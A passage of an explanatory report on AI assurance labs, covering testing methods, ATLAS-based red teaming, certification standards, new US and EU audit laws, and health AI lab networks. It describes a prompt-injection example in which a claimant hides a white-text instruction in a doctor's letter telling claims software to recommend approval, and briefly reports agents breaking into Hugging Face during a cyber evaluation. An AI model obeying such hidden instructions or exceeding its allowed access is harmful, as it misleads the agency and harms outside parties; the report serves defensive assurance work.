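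The main weakness of this method is that staff test only the changes they think of. They also need to know how often each condition occurs in the client's work.

### Comparing error rates between groups

A good overall score can hide a high error rate for a small group. To check for this, staff sort the test cases by characteristics such as age, sex, skin tone or first language and calculate the error rate for each group.

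A lab's tests should measure different kinds of error separately. An identity-verification system like those MITRE reviewed can reject the rightful holder of a passport or accept an impostor. If it rejects rightful holders from one group more often, those people will be delayed, while a higher rate of false acceptance is a security problem.

Error rates are much harder to bound for small groups. Suppose the claims software makes no serious errors on 1,000 files, but only 30 of them come from people who filled in the form in Somali. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.3% overall and nearly 10% for the Somali forms. To support "below 1%" for each of ten groups, staff would need about 300 trials per group without a serious error, or 3,000 in total. They also have to watch how many comparisons they make, because a test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce, on average, one false alarm in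 every twenty comparisons.

Testing software against past decisions can also hide bias in those decisions. If caseworkers used to refuse one group too readily, software that copies them will appear accurate for everyone. To detect this, the staff would need new decisions from people who don't know which group each claimant belongs to.

Equal error rates would not show that a system is fair in every sense, either. Ward and colleagues' map of assurance needs lists six under "equitable", including accessibility and participation. The office could have equal error rates for all groups and still use an online form that blind claimants can't fill in.

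### Red teaming with ATLAS

Robbins and colleagues advise red teamers to learn how the system works from its designers and to base their attacks on what real attackers do.

ATLAS gives testers a shared list of attacks to try. MITRE bases it on attacks observed in the real world and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. The catalogue is organised into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims.

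Many of the tactics also apply to ordinary computer attacks, but CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* identifies two that are specific to AI. One is getting access to the model, and it makes a big difference whether the attacker has a copy of the model or can only send questions to a public service. The other is preparing the attack, for example by training a similar model offline and practising on it.

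For the benefits office, prompt injection is an obvious technique to test. In this attack, someone hides an instruction to the model in material it will read. A claimant might upload a doctor's letter containing an instruction in white text to recommend approval. The lab's staff could build a copy of the office's software in SIREN, try dozens of such letters, and note which ones work and what would have stopped them.

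The ATLAS catalogue grew from 15 tactics and 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), to 16 tactics and about 101 techniques by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders. A red team that had worked through every technique in the September version would have missed about a third of the techniques in the May version. A red-team report should therefore state which version of ATLAS the team used.

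The recent work focuses on language models and on agents, which are AI systems that can take actions with little supervision. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe several changes that could help a lab:

- MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has a faster process for analysing major incidents.
- Users can filter techniques by maturity, meaning how much evidence there is that the technique works. One rated "feasible", for example, has worked in research.
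- MITRE and its partners have written code for simulating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Testers can swap in a different model and run the same attack again.

As of May 2026, the attack code was not yet public, but a release was planned. It could be especially useful after updates, when a lab needs to find out quickly whether old attacks work on the new version.

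Staff can also use ATLAS to study a system that is already in use. MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, by matching ways of attacking it to ATLAS techniques. The team looked for "chokepoints", the techniques that attackers depend on. Blocking a chokepoint may stop several attacks at once.

If a red team finds an attack that works and can repeat it, the system has that weakness. A failed attempt is much harder to interpret, because the system may be strong or the team may be weak. Kaur illustrates this with made-up numbers. If a team would break into 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones, its failure to break into a system cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. But if the team would break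 into 90% of both safe and unsafe systems, its failure is not evidence either way.

A lab shouldn't judge its red team only by how many attacks succeed. It could give the team some systems with planted weaknesses and some without, and count how often the team tells them apart. If the planted weaknesses resemble real ones, this would give the lab at least a rough idea of what a failed attack means.

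MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo for the next US administration, says that red teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas that the team investigated, but not generically "safe". A team that spent two weeks trying to extract private records may have learned nothing about whether the software can be tricked into approving false claims. New weaknesses also appear as attackers learn and developers update their systems.

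For these reasons, MITRE recommended that independent teams test high-risk systems before agencies buy them and keep testing them during use. MITRE does this kind of work and could benefit from the recommendation, but the argument for repeating the tests is still good.

### Experiments with people in the loop

Agencies often rely on a human to catch the AI's mistakes. A human-in-the-loop experiment has people work with the system on a realistic task and measures whether they catch its mistakes.

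The staff recruit people who do the relevant job, such as claims clerks, and give them files in which some of the AI's drafts are wrong. They can give the AI to half of the clerks and compare the two halves, or have every clerk work both with and without it. MITRE's test harness supports both designs. Comparing each clerk's work with and without the AI removes the effect of skill differences between clerks, but clerks may learn from the first round, so staff should vary which condition comes first.

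The staff should measure how often people accept the AI's output when it is wrong (over-reliance) and how often they reject it when it is right (under-reliance). The staff should also measure how accurate the final decisions are and how long they take.

A made-up example shows why this is worth testing. Suppose the software gets 5% of drafts wrong, and clerks working without it get 3% of decisions wrong:

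- If the clerks catch four out of five of the software's errors, 1% of the final decisions will be wrong, which is better than before.
- If they are rushed and catch only one in five, 4% will be wrong, which is worse than having no AI at all.

(This assumes that clerks never spoil a correct draft.) The software and its benchmark score are the same in both cases.

The main weakness is that people may behave differently in an experiment, because they know they are being watched and may suspect that some drafts are wrong. An afternoon in the lab also can't reproduce the effect of six months in which nearly every draft was fine. If lab staff plant an error in every fifth file, the clerks will probably stay alert, but if the staff plant one in every hundred, they will need a very large number of files to get a useful result.

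Twenty clerks who each check 50 files produce 1,000 decisions, but these are not 1,000 independent trials, because one careless clerk could account for most of the missed errors. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of clerks as well as the number of files, and the staff should analyse the results by clerk.

### Reviewing documents and interviewing people

Documents and interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in a system's outputs, such as a development team that never asked the users what they needed. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, present a prototype for this kind of review. The researchers, who are at Carnegie Mellon University, first published it in January 2026. It has four components:

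1. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of the system's life.
2. An interview protocol has questions for each role, from the organisation's leaders to the people whom the system affects.
3. A maturity matrix rates the team's practices and their results separately, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
4. A report template gives the whole system a grade and recommends improvements.

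One of the four possible grades is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This seems wise because it lets an assessor who has seen too little say so instead of having to pass or fail the system.

The researchers tried the prototype on two systems, with interviews of one to two hours. The first was a tool for tagging business documents, which a large private firm had already abandoned. They interviewed four of the firm's employees. One said managers had wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and there had been little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". A benchmark would not have revealed this problem, but an interview at the start might have saved the firm the cost of building the tool.

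The second was a system, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people, including three end users. One user wanted to know how the model affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to find out. Three teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost.

The researchers also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance after a ten-minute presentation of the prototype. Most of the experts thought that it was sound and that professionals could learn it easily, but they had several reservations:

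- Some thought that assessors could make different judgements about the same system, and one said that mistakes could be "quite severe".
- One found the prototype too high-level, and another thought that it was less suitable for general-purpose AI.
- One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

This is a very small trial. The researchers tested their own process, revised it between the two cases, and had no comparison group. They found the experts through personal contacts and referrals, and the experts judged the prototype without using it. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say they need larger studies that follow systems over time.

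The main limit is that the researchers did not collect data, performance records or documents from either system. The prototype is supposed to assess results as well as practices, but the trial mostly tested the interviews. The trial also didn't test whether better practices lead to better systems. The researchers assume they do and describe this as widely accepted. Part of the funding came from NIST and part from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

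The trial suggests that a few hours of interviews can reveal important problems, at least when people are frank. Staff may be less frank about a system that their managers still want to launch, so a lab should compare what people say with the system's records and test results.

### Monitoring and incident sharing

One big advantage of monitoring over lab tests is that the cases come from real use. Each month, the benefits office could ask a senior caseworker to decide 300 randomly chosen claims again without seeing the software's draft. If she found no serious errors for a year, the office would have 3,600 trials without one, and an upper bound of about 0.08% on the rate of serious errors. That assumes that she notices every error and that neither the software nor the mix of claims changes during the year.

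MITRE (2024) treats model drift, in which a model performs worse as conditions diverge from its training data, as inevitable. If the government introduced a new benefit in June, the January results would be of limited use for later claims. The office should look at recent months separately and decide in advance what error rate would make it stop using the software. Robbins and colleagues suggest adding automatic data recording, audits and reports of problems.

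Monitoring finds failures only after they have affected someone, and only if someone notices. People whom the software wrongly refuses may give up without appealing, and the office would miss them if it counted only appeals.

One office will also see few examples of a rare failure, so it helps to learn from other organisations' incidents. MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies (MITRE, 2024). It covers attacks and accidents. Anyone can submit an incident through a public website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports.

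MITRE had two models for this among the systems it runs: CVE, the public list of known software security flaws, and a database that the aviation industry uses to share safety information and spot hazards. CVE seems easier to imitate, since many organisations use the same software and can fix the same flaw. But an AI failure may depend on one office's documents, instructions and staff, and removing the details that identify the office could also remove those that explain the failure.

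MITRE does not appear to have published how many incidents people have submitted or whether the reports have prevented further incidents. Even with that information, nobody could calculate a failure rate, because organisations choose what to submit and nobody counts the uses that went well.

MITRE's initiative also doesn't replace a duty to report incidents. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notification of an incident to a government authority. The initiative is an example of the first, so a company can choose not to report a failure. When a lab does receive a useful report, it can write a new test case from it and check whether its clients' systems fail in the same way.

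## Can a lab certify that an AI system is safe?

Even after weeks of testing, an assurance lab can't give the benefits office a safety certificate for its claims software that means much. The lab can estimate how often the software fails, but someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable, and for most AI systems no authority has done so.

### What certification needs

A certificate normally depends on five things. An electric kettle has all of them, but the claims software has very few:

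| What certification needs | Electric kettle | Claims software in a US agency |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | A safety standard with limits on things like heat and leaking current | Federal policy requires a test, but no standard sets an acceptable rate of mix-ups |
| A test method with repeatable results | Two labs should get nearly the same figures for the same kettle | Two labs might choose different files, attacks and scoring rules |
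| An accredited tester | Many labs have accreditation for these tests | A lab could seek accreditation for a few narrow tests |
| An authority that decides | A product certifier | The agency decides whether to use the software, but nobody certifies it |
| A rule for when the certificate lapses | The maker changes the design or fails a factory inspection | There is no certificate, though an assurance plan can state when to test again |

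The lack of written requirements is the most basic problem. Suppose the lab finds that the software mixes up two claimants once in 2,000 files. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how often clerks make the same mistake, how quickly the office can correct it, and what happens to the claimants in the meantime. Test results can inform this decision, but a lab's staff have no mandate to make it for the public.

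In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) similarly want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need an independent check, and IVOs to apply them. IVOs are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI.

Some AI systems are more like the kettle, usually because a regulator already approved products of that kind before they contained AI. For example, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI-enabled medical devices before companies can sell them in the United States.

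### Four international standards

A buyer may come across four standards from ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies:

- ISO/IEC 17025 is for testing laboratories. A lab must show that it has competent staff, suitable equipment and valid methods, and that it understands how uncertain its measurements are.
- ISO/IEC 17065 is for organisations that certify products. It covers how they review the evidence, decide on a certificate, keep checking the product, and withdraw the certificate if necessary.
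- ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that develop or use AI. It describes an AI management system, which includes policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits.
- ISO/IEC 42006 is for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It sets out what their auditors need to know about AI and how they should run the audit.

Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers particular tests, so a lab may be accredited for one test but not another. A lab could plausibly be accredited for measuring accuracy on a fixed set of claim files, because a second lab could repeat the measurement. Red teaming fits the standard less easily, because the result depends heavily on the testers' skill and imagination.

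Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators prove their skills in independent proficiency tests, as forensic laboratories do. A red team could be tested on systems with planted weaknesses. Outsiders would have to run the test because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, an IVO cannot credibly certify its own evaluators or methods.

Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier may not design the products it certifies or consult for its clients, and the person who decides on a certificate must not have done the evaluation. This would be a problem for a lab like MITRE's, whose process includes helping the client choose remedies. If the lab's staff recommended a new check on claim numbers and then certified the software, they would be judging their own advice. A lab would therefore have to choose, for each client, between helping and certifying. Helping seems more useful while there are so few requirements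 to certify against.

Buyers can easily misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the vendor of the claims software has one, auditors have checked that the vendor has a system for managing AI risks and follows it, but they have not measured how often the software mixes up claimants. The vendor could identify that risk, record it, put a manager in charge of it, and still sell software that makes the mistake too often. Better auditors under ISO/IEC 42006 would not change this, because they would still audit the management system.

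The certificate may also cover only part of the vendor's business, so the benefits office should ask what it covers. The certificate is some evidence that the vendor is well organised, but the office should ask separately for test results on the software.

### MITRE's drone example

MITRE does not present its lab as a certifier. Robbins and colleagues illustrate the division of work with the example of a drone maker that uses AI in its flight software to improve performance and wants certification.

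Its developers start by listing the applicable rules in the assurance plan, including any gaps. Two existing aviation documents cover much of the work:

- DO-178C is guidance on software in aircraft. Developers have to connect each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and show that their tests exercise the code. The more dangerous a failure would be, the more evidence they need.
- ARP4761 is guidance on assessing the safety of the whole aircraft. Engineers list the ways it could fail, work out the consequences, and trace each serious failure back to the faults that could cause it.

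Robbins and colleagues say that AI components need new guidelines. DO-178C, the standard used to certify flight software, illustrates why. An engineer can point to the lines of ordinary flight software that limit how far a drone tilts, but in a neural network that behaviour is spread over thousands or millions of numbers learned from data. A short test flight might run every line of code that does the arithmetic and still reveal almost nothing about how the drone will react to an unfamiliar gust.

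More flight tests alone can't show that a system meets a strict safety target. For large passenger aircraft, the usual target is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. A drone's target would probably be less strict, but even a much looser target would require an impractical amount of testing. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how engineers designed the software, which a learned component lacks.

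A lab can help by simulating gusts and broken sensors, finding the conditions in which the AI begins to fail, and checking whether the assurance plan has missed a risk. It might also suggest that the company add a simple, conventional program that checks the AI's commands and takes over if they would tilt the drone too far. Engineers can assess that program under the existing guidance, so the drone's safety depends less on the AI.

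In the example, regulators work with industry and standards bodies to decide what new rules the AI needs. The company then gathers evidence from engineering reviews, analysis, simulations and flight tests, and the regulator decides whether to certify the drone. Once the drone is flying, regulators check that it follows the operating rules, such as Part 107, the US rules for small drones, and the developers keep collecting safety data.

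The regulator has good reasons to keep the decision. It has legal authority, can ground the drone later, and answers to the people under the flight path as well as to the manufacturer. A lab usually lacks these powers and this accountability, however good its tests are.

The example is hypothetical, and Robbins and colleagues leave the difficult part, the new guidance, to others. Until that guidance exists, a lab can produce a lot of evidence about the AI component, but nobody will know how much is enough.

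### Why a finding does not carry over

Even with clear requirements, a certificate would apply only to the system that someone tested. The evaluation boundary should record exactly what that was. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it should cover at least:

- the version of the system, its components and its connections to other software
- the permitted and excluded uses, and the setting
- the users, the people affected, and which decisions remain with humans
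- the data and outside tools that strongly influence the results
- the safeguards and oversight that the finding takes into account
- anything the evaluators left out, and how that limits their conclusion.

They argue that a finding should never apply to a developer, a family of models or a brand. Evaluators have to review it whenever the model changes, even to a better one, because the new model could still do worse on the files that matter most. The finding also doesn't automatically apply to another office. A system that works well on housing claims with experienced clerks may do badly with new clerks, or on disability claims, which often include long medical letters.

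Buyers might pay too little attention to the part of the boundary that covers what evaluators left out. Kalkar and colleagues describe a case in Michigan, where the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data about its automated system. When state auditors asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely information, which delayed the audits. A certificate that ignored such a gap would give claimants false confidence. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a legitimate result, so that a company can't improve its outcome by withholding information.

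Strict boundaries make reassessment frequent and expensive. If a vendor updates its model every month and a full assessment takes two months, the certificate will always be out of date. A sensible rule would distinguish between changes that need a full assessment, changes that need a few repeat tests, and trivial changes that need neither. The assurance plan can set this rule for one client, and the lab can make the second assessment cheaper than the first by reusing its tests.

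### Can anyone assure a model in general?

Because context matters so much, Robbins and colleagues at MITRE call it "not particularly useful, or even feasible" to try to assure AI in a general sense. They would build on the rules and regulators that each sector already has. This seems right for the claims software. The same language model could draft emails in one office and refuse benefits in another, and no single test could show that it was safe for both.

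The argument is weaker for the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. If a model can give expert help in making a biological weapon, the danger doesn't depend much on whether it is meant to draft emails or read claims, because a malicious user will ignore the intended use. The agency that bought the model may never see the harm, and assessing the agency's own system would be the wrong way to look for it.

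An AI system can also cause harm before it has a customer. According to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026 (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). An assurance lab would have had no deployed system to examine.

It makes sense to test frontier models apart from any particular use, because a finding that a model can plan a serious cyberattack matters whoever uses it. But the result is closer to a warning than a certificate. Failing to find a dangerous ability doesn't show that the model can do a particular job, such as reading scanned claim forms.

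Kalkar and colleagues worry that the current focus on catastrophic risks will mean there is no good evidence about the more common harms of deployed systems. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, and a broader remit for IVOs could bring such organisations more work. But their worry is reasonable, because the American laws and bills on verification do mostly concern frontier models.

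### What the law requires

By October 2026, several US states had passed laws about AI auditors or verifiers, and Congress was considering others. The table compares them with a voluntary US agreement and the European Union's AI Act.

| Measure | Who must undergo a check? | Who does it? | What is the consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | Nobody, but companies may volunteer | IVOs that the state designates | A court can consider an audit, but it doesn't settle the case |
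| California AB 1405 (law) | Nobody new: it regulates audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law | From 2029, only registered auditors | The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | An independent third party | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for violations |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | Nobody, but companies may volunteer | Up to five IVOs in a pilot | Possible support for the company's case in a civil lawsuit |
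| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier models, twice a year | IVOs licensed by CAISSI | None yet |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | None yet |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Six companies that signed it | An external auditor | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act (law) | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | Usually the company that provides the system | It cannot lawfully sell the system without passing, and may face fines |

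#### California

Under an early version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications as safe, and to withdraw the certificate if a product stopped meeting their requirements. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records these provisions and their removal.

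That version would have made a certificate valuable to developers, giving them a reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final law is much more modest. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria and application rules for IVOs, but no one is required to hire one. The law also states that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system, and that an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit about harm. The Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

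Written requirements are also still missing. A later draft would have had a state commission develop standards for assessing AI systems. The final law instead requires the agency to identify and consider standards that others have published, so it can use only those that already exist.

AB 1405, which the governor signed with SB 813, bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting "covered" audits in California from 1 January 2029. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A lab that tests software to help an agency choose a product would probably not need to register for that work.

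Under the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must describe the limits of each audit, including gaps in their access. They also may not audit anything they helped to design, a rule that MITRE's assessment of its own hospital robot would have broken if it had been a covered audit. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and an earlier draft would have barred them from taking one there for a year afterwards.

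Registration is much weaker than accreditation. An auditor has to list any accreditations it holds and explain why its methods are reliable, but it doesn't have to pass a test of competence before it joins the register. The law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

#### Illinois

Illinois has the strictest of the new state laws. The governor signed it in July 2026, and it is the first in the country to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reporting by companies to independent verification.

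The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The audit duty applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping someone make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

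From 2028, an outside auditor must report each year on whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, and assess its internal controls. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

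This is mostly an audit of process, like one under ISO/IEC 42001. The developer chooses the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the developer did what it promised. A developer could pass by carefully following a weak framework. The law neither requires the auditor to test the model nor gives the auditor the power to stop a release.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The published report may be a stronger incentive, because customers, insurers and journalists can read it, but that depends on how much the developer redacts.

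#### Connecticut and other states

Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot, and a policy institute will evaluate the results and make recommendations (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The General Assembly's official analysis of an earlier bill described the purpose as ensuring compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. The legislature later moved the program into HB 5222 in substantially similar form.

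Companies can choose whether to take part. Kalkar and colleagues classify the pilot as covering AI systems, unlike the Illinois law, which focuses on models. The pilot could therefore produce useful evidence about ordinary uses such as hiring or benefits, if companies submit systems for those uses. Fathom, a group that campaigns for IVOs, welcomed the program as the first to put the idea into practice. But the companies that volunteer will probably be those that expect to do well, so a high pass rate would be weak evidence about the rest of the market.

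Virginia has only ordered a study of IVOs. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the attorney general license them and revoke the licence of any whose methods became obsolete. That seems useful, because a verifier might otherwise keep using tests that new models pass easily.

#### Federal proposals and the White House Accord

Two proposals in Congress would go further than Illinois. Kalkar and colleagues describe the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, under which IVOs would audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. CAISSI would be the main licensing body. The draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. This could make IVOs easier to recruit, but it would leave people with little recourse against a careless one. The draft would also override some state laws on AI.

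The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would require an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce. It would also have CAISSI develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which would begin to supply the missing written requirements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk.

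None of this was law by early October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). If a company ignored its auditor's advice, the main consequence would be damage to its reputation.

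#### The European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) comes closest to product certification. It requires a check, called a conformity assessment, that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. The provider can then sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the system, as manufacturers do with products such as kettles.

For most of the high-risk uses that the act lists, the provider assesses the system itself. An independent certifier, called a notified body, must take part for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for the listed uses and up to five for AI in regulated products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment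 do not. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, even though the EU already had a law, a deadline and a system of certifiers.

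The act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the models don't go through a conformity assessment or receive a CE mark.

The claims software would probably count as high-risk in the EU, because the act lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. But an EU benefits office wouldn't necessarily get an independent opinion, because the vendor could do the conformity assessment itself. None of the US audit duties in the table would apply to the software, since its vendor doesn't develop a frontier model.

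## Can one lab become a national network?

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, said its lab could serve as "a blueprint for a national network of AI assurance facilities", according to the New England Council's *MITRE and UMass Chan to open new AI Assurance and Discovery Lab*. The first lab would pay to develop the methods, and labs for health, transport and other sectors could then reuse them. Healthcare is the best test of this idea because people have tried hardest to do it there.

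### The first copy

In April 2024, Massachusetts announced a grant for a Health AI Assurance Laboratory at UMass Chan Medical School in Worcester, with MITRE as a partner. MITRE had opened its own lab in McLean about two weeks earlier. The state gave $555,000, and private investors were to add $137,000, according to MassTech, the state's technology agency. That is a small sum for a lab, but the school already had most of what it needed. UMass Chan lists a team that manages clinical data, a secure cloud platform, a development centre for medical devices, and a 24,000-square-foot simulation centre. Miles Thompson, who was to head the McLean lab, joined two of the school's doctors in leading the new one.

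Companies package their AI so it can run in the lab's computing environment, where staff often test it on records from local hospitals. In one case, the lab's leaders built a database of millions of electrocardiograms from racially diverse patients to test a tool that predicts heart complications in pregnant women, according to the Worcester Business Journal's *Making sure AI works*, published in January 2026. The simulation centre has also had volunteers try a new medical app. Staff watched to see whether the volunteers could download and understand it, and whether it gave clinicians enough information to make a decision.

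The leaders had expected to work mainly on clinical tools, such as diagnostic aids, but have since become more interested in what David McManus, one of the doctors, calls "not that sexy" uses, such as taking notes during appointments and scheduling colonoscopies. These are less risky, but probably harder to test once for all hospitals, because a scheduling tool depends heavily on each hospital's staff and routines.

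The lab also needed paying customers. In 2025 it made a two-year agreement with Red Cell Partners, an investment firm that builds health and security startups, to evaluate some of the firm's products at cost. Adrian Zai, the other doctor, described the deal as "a feeder system of AI companies" and a way to find out how quickly the lab could finish a test, according to UMass Chan (2025). The school says it will certify products as well as test them, but it doesn't say which requirements the products must meet.

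The lab does not appear to have published any results, such as how the pregnancy tool performed or how many products it has tested. The Worcester Business Journal describes the lab as completing its first nine months of operation, so it may have taken about a year to start work after the grant. The lab shows that a medical school with data and a simulation centre can set up a copy cheaply, but there is little evidence so far that the copy makes hospitals' AI safer.

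### A plan for thirty health labs

A much larger plan appeared online in December 2023, three months before MITRE opened its lab. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues, 2024) argued that healthcare had plenty of guidance on evaluating AI but no public, nationwide way to apply it. It proposed a network of labs, run as a partnership between government and industry.

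The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, took on building the network. Its head, Brian Anderson, had helped found it in 2021 while working as MITRE's chief digital health physician. In early 2024 he expected about 30 labs within the year and promised to publish report cards on AI models in a public registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. The labs would be at member institutions such as Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic, according to Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit*. They would evaluate a model before deployment, during its introduction and while it was in use.

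The Biden administration supported the idea, and in September 2024 the deputy head of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that the government would launch a national network of labs. Anderson said at the time that he didn't know what the announcement meant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. A month later, about 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met to discuss the plan. They were still asking who the labs' main customers would be, who would pay for the tests, and how poorer hospitals would get the results.

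### Would the labs protect large companies?

Critics of the plan included a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in health startups. It argued that representatives of Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic drove CHAI's leadership, and that the labs would give big companies more control over which AI products could enter the market. It said new companies would then struggle to compete. Republican lawmakers made a similar point in a June 2024 letter to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They supported CHAI's objectives but warned the agency against outsourcing its role to a body that gave small businesses no secure place in its governance. Two federal officials left CHAI's board the next month.

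CHAI replied that the labs were not part of any government regulatory process. Anderson also denied that CHAI was a gatekeeper and said it was trying to build trust through transparency.

A lab can keep a product off the market only if buyers or regulators insist on the lab's approval. CHAI's labs had no such power, but they could have acquired it. In January 2025, HHS wrote that it might consider new rules to support a public-private approach to checking health AI. Even without a rule, hospitals might have stopped buying products that had no report card. A startup would then have depended on a lab at a large medical centre that might be developing a competing product.

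Large companies could also benefit if there were no labs, since a hospital that can't judge a startup's product may buy from a supplier it knows. Whether labs help or hurt small companies therefore depends a lot on the price of a test and who sets the standards.

### Why each hospital needs its own check

The other main objection is that a model's performance varies between hospitals. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an AI tool looks for signs of heart failure. It catches 80% of the patients who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

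- At a specialist heart centre, 100 of the patients have heart failure. The tool correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 others, so 47% of its warnings are right.
- At a rural hospital, only 20 patients have it. The tool correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 98 others, so 14% of its warnings are right.

The tool is equally accurate in both places, but the rural doctors will see six false alarms for every real case and may start to ignore it. The rural hospital could predict that ratio from national test results if it knew how common heart failure was among its patients. But the 80% and 10% can also change with the equipment, the patients, or the way nurses record symptoms, and the hospital can find that out only from its own data.

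Such a check is hard for a small hospital. If 2% of its patients have heart failure, it needs about 5,000 patient records to find 100 cases. If the tool catches 80 of those 100, its true catch rate at that hospital could still plausibly be between 71% and 87%.

John Halamka, who helped write the original proposal, and Paul Cerrato warned in Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* that if the network ignored how local hospitals work, the algorithms it approved would probably fall short. They considered having each provider build its own lab, but this would put small hospitals at a disadvantage. They thought commercial labs run by large AI developers were not ideal for ethical reasons. Shah and colleagues suggested starting with a few labs that would try different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

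### How the plan changed

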